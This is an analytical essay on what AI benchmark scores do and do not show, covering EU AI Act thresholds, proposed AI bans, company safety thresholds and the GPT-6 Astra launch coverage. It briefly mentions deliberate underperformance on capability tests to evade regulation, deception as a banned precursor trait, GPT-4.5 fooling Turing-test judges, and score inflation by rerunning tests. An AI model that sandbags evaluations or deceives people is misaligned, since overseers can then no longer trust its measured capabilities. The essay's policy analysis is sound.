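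Two other results support them. The Remote Labor Index relies on human evaluators, yet its best score rose more than sixfold in nine months. Forecasting needs judgement about politics, business and people, and the best bots have almost caught up with professionals. But forecasts eventually get a definite score, and developers can practise on thousands of past questions, so forecasting is somewhere between a proof and a research plan in how easily systems can be trained and tested on it.

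Part of the gap may also come from whether the model's output can be checked. OpenAI's model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it received, which was a historic achievement because mathematicians and proof-checking software could set the failures aside. If a consultant's reports were excellent 9 per cent of the time and the client couldn't tell which ones, the client would soon stop reading them. Checking also makes it worthwhile to try again. With a 9 per cent chance per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 61 per cent chance of producing at least one success, but only a checker can pick it out. A system with the same underlying ability in both kinds of work could therefore seem far more capable in the one where its output can be checked.

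To separate these explanations, researchers would need tasks that differ only in whether a program can check them. At present, open-ended tasks also tend to be longer, vaguer and more dependent on background knowledge than checkable ones. Researchers could choose tasks of both kinds that skilled people find equally hard, write down their predictions in advance, and have experts mark all the work without knowing who or what produced it.

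| Experiment | Expected if ability is general but under-used | Expected if strength is limited to checkable tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give models the same background, tools and time as experienced staff | Open-ended work reaches the staff's level | Open-ended work stays well below it |
| Train a model further on mathematics and code alone | Open-ended work improves too | Open-ended work hardly changes |
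| Allow one attempt at each checkable task, with no automatic checks | Results stay well ahead of open-ended work only if the checks weren't the main advantage | Results stay well ahead, because the model has learned these tasks better |

The second experiment would be the most informative, because it changes one model instead of comparing different ones. Zhou and colleagues' results hint at what it might find. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, and also at questions about what other people believe and intend. But there were only about 300 of these questions, each had a known answer, and the models also differed in other ways. A similar gain on work that only an experienced person could judge would be much stronger evidence that the ability is general.

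## Using test results in laws, contracts and safety rules

Legislators, companies and safety teams have to act before researchers have settled whether AI's strength at checkable tasks extends to other work. Their rules also need a threshold that each system either meets or doesn't, which a profile of separate abilities doesn't provide.

### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur), Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products.

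This definition is based on breadth, like Chen and colleagues', but it doesn't require human-level performance or any ability to handle unfamiliar problems. That suits the law's purpose. If a thousand companies build the same model into their products, a fault in it affects all of them, however intelligent the model is. The drawback is that "significant", "competently" and "wide" have no numbers attached, so a developer can't tell how many tasks are enough.

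EU lawmakers and officials have used measures of size to indicate whether a model is general. The European Commission quotes recital 98, an explanatory note in the Act, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data without human labels. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and few people would call it competent at a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, listed in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, instead use more than 10²³ training operations as an indication for models that generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech can exceed that threshold and still fall outside the definition, so someone has to check which tasks a model can do.

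### Computing power as a stand-in

Under the EU AI Act, heavier duties, including adversarial testing, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with suitable methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single additions or multiplications). The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

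Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training text can estimate the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

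Computing power has advantages as a stand-in for ability. Developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test. Unlike test questions, it can't leak into the training data. Among models built in much the same way, those trained with more computing power are usually better.

A legal presumption that applies above 10²⁵ training operations misclassifies models that are built differently. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, it still beat Llama-3.1-405B on most benchmarks, so the presumption covers Llama but not the model that scored higher. The count also leaves out anything that happens after training, such as a better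 harness.

The Act provides a way to correct each kind of mistake. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below it. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* starts with parameters, training data and computation. The fifth of the seven criteria covers benchmarks, along with the model's autonomy, its tools and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". This adaptability is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but the annex doesn't specify a test for it or how much it should count.

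Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, any threshold or benchmark should be a strong predictor of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This is a demanding standard because the three are different. A rarely used model and a popular one can have equal abilities, but a fault in the popular one will do more damage.

A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes identifying high-impact models by the principal components of their benchmark scores. This could catch an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, but the result depends on which benchmarks and models are included. Developers usually have reason to inflate their scores to impress customers, but this approach would give those who want to avoid regulation a reason to do badly. A regulator would therefore need to check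 for deliberate underperformance as well as leaked answers.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. In principle, a model could stop meeting it while remaining as dangerous as before.

Fixed computing thresholds have the opposite problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself. A US bill from 2025 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. This would prevent an official from extending the law alone,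 but it could leave an outdated threshold in force for years.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology that would change once OpenAI achieved AGI. Originally, only OpenAI could declare that it had done so, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*, even though it had the most to gain from the declaration. The blog monkfrom.earth traces how the meaning of AGI changed.

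| Date | What would count as AGI | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | Under OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Somebody has to list the work and value it. |
| December 2024 | Reportedly, about $100 billion in profit | Profit measures a business. |
| October 2025 | Whatever an independent expert panel verified after OpenAI declared it | Experts disagree about what the term means. |
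| April 2026 | Nothing, because the companies removed AGI from the contract's terms | None |

Accountants could check the profit figure. But a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow program that everyone needed, and a far more capable system could lose money because it was expensive to run or competitors sold something similar for less.

The expert panel would at least have stopped OpenAI from deciding alone, but to apply the charter's definition it would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" includes. Suppose that 40 per cent of all wages are for work done entirely on a computer, and that an AI system outperforms people at all of it. The system doesn't meet the definition if the panel counts all work, since 40 per cent isn't most, but it does if the panel excludes physical work. Benchmark results couldn't show which reading the companies had agreed to.

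The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI limited how much depended on the panel that would verify AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, even after AGI. In a joint statement of February 2026, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they made OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they did not have to agree on a test to settle those payments.

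### Bans on "precursor" traits

Legislators can't drop the question so easily if they want to ban something. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill has not become law, and it faces long odds in Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

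Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced on 23 September instead covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Chen and colleagues argue that current AI already matches people across a broad range, so the first wording could have banned existing models, and a company that announced AGI might have been admitting to a crime. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came on the day OpenAI released Astra.

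How precise a legal definition has to be depends on its consequences. A Senate bill from 2025 also refers to AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, but according to BillTrack50, it would only set up a temporary committee to prepare for the effects on national defence. If the definition in that bill is too loose, the committee meets sooner than necessary, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill someone could go to prison for up to 20 years.

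The bill also bans any system that has any one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together describe five of the six.

| Trait | Measurement it would need | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Research progress with and without the system | "Greatly" has no number. |
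| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Attacks on realistic, defended networks that are new to the system | The result depends on the tools and time that testers allow. |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Trials comparing people with and without the system | Testers have to use harmless substitute tasks. |
| Deceiving humans | Situations in which misleading someone would help the system reach a goal | Almost any chatbot can bluff in a game. |
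| Modifying its own functions | A record of what the system can change about itself | It is unclear whether the harness counts as part of the system. |

These traits all come in degrees, but the ban depends on whether a system has the trait at all. GPT-4.5 literally deceived the judges in a Turing test who took it for the human. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself route-finding programs during a game, which might count as modifying its functions. A court could read the words more narrowly, but a developer who could go to prison would want to know beforehand whether the ban covers their system.

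Reason objects that the bill would punish what systems could do instead of harm they have done, but this is a weak objection by itself because laws on explosives do the same. Its stronger objection is that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have, since the sponsors themselves say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors may want that, but then the list would ban current AI and couldn't also serve as an early warning of superintelligence.

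Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI). That bill would depend on the first trait. The best available measurement is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled, and Reason leaves open whether that is "great" acceleration. The estimate covers improvement on well-specified tasks, so overall research progress may have accelerated less.

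### A wait for a "much stronger" model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait is easy to enforce once it begins, but it is hard to decide when a model is "much stronger".

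Suppose a law required a wait for any model that was much stronger than the previous one, and defined "much stronger" as having at least double the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. A laboratory could avoid every wait by improving the horizon by 40 per cent at a time. After six such models, the horizon would be about 7.5 times as long (1.4⁶). The law could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait. Two 40 per cent improvements would then add up to 96 per cent, and the third would trigger the rule.

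The law would also have to specify the test and the harness, because the choice of harness can determine whether leading models get similar or very different scores, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The wait is meant to come before a laboratory uses the model internally, so public leaderboard results would arrive too late. Evaluators would need access to unreleased models, which is a good reason to combine the wait with Amodei's other measures.

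### Company thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies mostly avoid the question of general intelligence in their own safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its highest level for cybersecurity, "critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Testers can observe whether a model meets this criterion without having to define intelligence.

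*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. This doesn't mean that OpenAI found such capabilities. A safety team can use an easy test to rule out a danger, because a model that fails the basic steps of an attack probably can't carry out the whole attack. If the model passes, the team can no longer use that test to rule out the danger, but the result doesn't prove that the model could succeed against a real target.

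Ruling out a danger also requires seriously trying to get the model's best performance. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If a safety team ran a hacking test with settings that held the model back in the same way, it could approve a model much more dangerous than its score suggested.

Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed models against these thresholds. A company that sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides how to respond to the results can weaken its safety rules at any of those steps, even if it has clearly identified the danger.

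### Expert answers and novice hands

Biology has the clearest evidence of how much a test score can differ from the danger it is used to estimate. OpenAI's framework treats a model as high-risk if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, beyond what they could do without it. The usual tests instead measure how well the model answers questions. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists answered 22.1 per cent of questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. These scores do not show how much o3 would help a novice do the laboratory work.

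Hong and colleagues tested that kind of conclusion in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The tasks were harmless but used techniques similar to those needed to build a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

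The scores and this result could differ because the virology test measures the model alone, while the trial measures a person using it. A novice may not know which question to ask or recognise a bad answer, and written advice can't give them manual skill.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished in either group that a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate. Novices with AI did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55 per cent without, although chance could explain that difference too. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

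The result covers only novices using models from mid-2025. Today's models are much stronger, and a trained biologist might get more out of any of them than a novice would. The trial strongly suggests that exam scores overstated the danger from novices at the time, but it is poor evidence about the danger now. Repeating it with each generation of models would be slow and expensive, but safety teams could use a few such trials to learn which cheaper tests predict the results.

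### Which mistake costs more

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A team that followed the guidance would have to notice early on that a question-and-answer test doesn't measure how much a model helps novices. The guidance covers only automated benchmarks, so it can't replace a laboratory trial.

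A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), distinguishes observed from expected accuracy, a difference that matters most near a threshold. Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 80 per cent, and a model answers 156 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 78 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 72 to 84. In a test for a dangerous ability, the team can't rule out that the model is over the threshold, and in a test of competence at handling benefit claims, the developer hasn't shown that the model is good enough. How the score should be interpreted therefore depends on which mistake would be worse.

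A simple rule for that choice is to take a precaution when

probability of the danger × loss it would cause > cost of the precaution

If a disaster would cost $200 billion and a precaution would prevent the whole loss, a 90-day wait that costs $1 billion is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 0.5 per cent. A permanent ban that costs $100 billion in lost benefits needs a probability above 50 per cent. These figures are invented, and real ones would be disputed, but they show why inconclusive test results could justify Amodei's wait without justifying a permanent ban.

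Acting on inflated scores can do serious harm. A benefits office might replace its staff with a system that passes exams but can't handle unusual claims, or a government might restrict useful medical research because of a danger that appears only in tests. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because the system is "not AGI". Quill, the imaginary model that needs thousands of rounds to learn a card game, fails several definitions of general intelligence. If it could also find unknown flaws in hospital software, hospitals would need protection from it as urgently as from a system that met those definitions.

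## Telling the public what a result shows

Few people read the technical report on an AI test. Most learn about the result from a launch announcement, a headline or an executive's post, which tend to leave out details of how the test was run. With GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, anyone can see what was left out, because the testers published all their scores on launch day.

### From a score to "AGI has arrived"

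OpenAI's launch post called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It opened with scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A table further down compared Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, so the mismatch made an eightfold improvement look almost thirteenfold.

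Some reporters noticed that the comparison with other models wasn't straightforward, and Franzen (2026) warned of this on launch day in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The news site The Next Web (TNW), however, compared 99.9 with 7.8 without mentioning the harnesses. It published a correction a few days later, noting that the same comparison had run widely elsewhere. It said the fair comparison was 62.7 against 7.8, which it still called an enormous jump.

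Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* quoted him accurately but then made a broader claim, describing a system that "reaches human parity on novel problem-solving". The benchmark's small grid games are only one kind of novel problem. ARC Prize itself cautioned that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

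Several other scores changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the launch post. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, then rose to 83. An advance draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which matches its result at maximum reasoning effort. The published 99.9 per cent was the best result from six effort levels.

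OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. The changes don't prove that OpenAI did this, since some favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI reversed others. But readers couldn't tell why a score had changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, suggests that companies explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score, which would take little effort.

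### The case for an "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious than some of the headlines suggested. At the press briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He left people to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", a phrase used in many headlines, including *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

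In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says he expects the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. He cares about whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he doesn't mind if it does so by writing notes instead of changing its internal parameters. His main evidence is that Astra can use a screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does, so it can use almost any software. He also says that some instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written for its models now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods on its own.

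These are better reasons than one high score. People do thousands of different tasks through a computer screen, so a system that can operate any program has real breadth. But Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which covers work in business software. OpenAI's tables compare these scores only with other models' scores, so they can't show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as the company's charter requires. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test based on real work products. The launch results also didn't include a test of learning from a user over weeks or months, which Brockman's standard seems to call for.

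NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered less of an argument. On 6 September he wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 NVIDIA chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he also promised 400,000 more chips on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution.

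Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him then whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, points to his commercial motive. That motive is a reason to check his claim, though it doesn't refute it. Huang gave readers no standard to check it against.

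The consultancy Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, before it assessed Astra, so it could not have tailored them to that system. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra on learning, collaboration and building tools, and concludes that it has reached the first of four stages of AGI. However, Forrester's general definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains, while its first stage requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision. A system could therefore count as AGI on this scale without being either autonomous or general.

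Forrester also mentions Astra's 62.7 per cent and the software libraries it wrote during play as if they came from the same test. Astra wrote those libraries with the PRO-LONG harness, not the Standard one.

Critics of the AGI claim sometimes overstated their case as well. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would count against a human-like range of abilities, but not against breadth as Chen and colleagues define it, since people also fail at simple things. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney didn't believe that Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a good reason to withhold judgement, but not to conclude that Astra isn't AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's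 chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

### Checking the claim against proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared the evidence for Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Some of the evidence it discusses concerns Astra more directly than the rest.

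| Evidence | Examples | How far it supports a claim about Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results for Astra itself | ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, OSWorld 2.0, Humanity's Last Exam | Directly, but only for the abilities these tests cover |
| Results for earlier GPT models | Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for | Indirectly, because nobody has shown that Astra would do the same |
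| A result from a stronger OpenAI model | A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow | Weakly, because Astra only formalised and verified it |
| No direct result | Tests in areas where nobody has evaluated Astra | Not at all |

The Society lists areas, such as robotics and driving, that OpenAI's launch results leave out. Whether the omissions matter depends on the definition of general intelligence. Someone who excludes physical skills from it can ignore these gaps, but still shouldn't credit Astra with another model's mathematics. A company's systems may together be able to do almost everything without any one of them being general.

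The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited them after complaining that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester objects that several of the tasks demand something closer to superintelligence. If so, passing would be impressive, but failing wouldn't show that a system was below the human level.

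### Names that suggest a conclusion

Some readers will take a score as evidence of general intelligence just because of the test's name. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) praised the ARC-AGI result but added that it wasn't proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task".

OpenAI's launch table shows how unreliable benchmark names can be. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Sol scored 60.9, so anyone who took the name literally would conclude that intelligence had barely improved. On ARC-AGI-3, the improvement with the same harness was 55 points. OpenAI's post also called Astra the world's most intelligent model, although it reported higher Intelligence Index scores for three Anthropic models. The index and ARC-AGI-3 measure different things, and neither result settles which model is more intelligent.

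Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects such as ancient Palmyrene script and the tendons of hummingbirds (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*). Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of it. The benchmark's creators warn that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence", although the name implies that nothing will be left to test once a machine passes.

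Plainer descriptions would leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

| Name | What it suggests | Plainer description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence index | A measurement of one quantity called intelligence | Weighted average of nine benchmarks (in version 5) |
| AGI score of 57% | More than halfway to AGI | 57 of 100 points on a checklist of ten abilities |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The final test of human ability | Specialist questions with known answers |
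| PhD-level science | The ability to do a scientist's job | High marks on multiple-choice questions written by specialists |

"PhD-level" is especially misleading because universities award a PhD for original research, not for answering other people's questions. A model might also be able to do such research, but a multiple-choice score can't establish that.

Researchers seem to have studied benchmarks far more than they have studied the people who read about them, so it is hard to say how much benchmark names mislead anyone. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly split people into two groups, tell one that a model scored 62.7 per cent on "ARC-AGI-3" and the other that it got the same score on "a set of short puzzle games", and ask both whether they would trust it to run a small office. A clear difference in their answers would be due to the description.

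### Reading too much into a low score

Low scores can be just as misleading. In January 2026, Riemer and Peter reported that AI was "failing" Humanity's Last Exam, with a best score of 38.3 per cent. But the exam has no pass mark, and few people could answer questions in so many specialities. Its creators had rejected any question that leading models could answer at the time, so the first scores, such as 2.7 per cent for GPT-4o, were low by design. By September, OpenAI's table listed 65 per cent for Fable 5.1, although that model was allowed to use tools.

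Riemer and Peter also argue that exam results for AI measure "only performance on the test itself". This claim is too strong, because Zhou and colleagues used models' answers on some benchmarks to predict their success on others much better than chance. Riemer and Peter's practical advice is to test a model on the work one needs done, which is sound whether the model's scores are strong or weak.

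In March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model had scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which the test's creators took as a sign of how far AI was from human-like adaptability. That was a reasonable description of those models under those conditions. But the scores didn't prove that scaling, meaning training larger models with more computing power, could never succeed, because the test covered only models that already existed.

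Just over five months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run yet, so scale probably helped. But the company also credited reinforcement learning, so Astra's success doesn't show that scale alone was enough.

Astra's results suggest that a system can learn unfamiliar games by itself and still fall short of AGI. Chollet did not allow for this possibility in March, when he argued that either AGI is possible and a true AGI will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, or AI will always need human help with each new task.

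Forrester's summary, that the test went "from unsolvable to solved in six months", is wrong about both the start and the end of that period. A score below 1 per cent did not show that the games were unsolvable for AI, and Astra came close to solving all of them only with OpenAI's memory features.

### Rewriting the headline

A journalist could describe the Astra result in any of these ways:

- **Overstated:** AGI has arrived, as OpenAI's new model scores 99.9 per cent on a test of general intelligence, up from 7.8.
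- **Understated:** OpenAI's record score came from extra software, so Astra is no better at new problems than earlier models.
- **Accurate:** With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful first-time player on 96 per cent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, but this doesn't show that it can handle open-ended work.

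The overstated version compares scores from different harnesses and bases its conclusion on the test's name. The understated one leaves out the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent with the same harness. The accurate version names the system, the conditions, the people it was compared with, the test and the main limit. It is too long for a headline, but "OpenAI model learns puzzle games in fewer moves than typical players" would fit.
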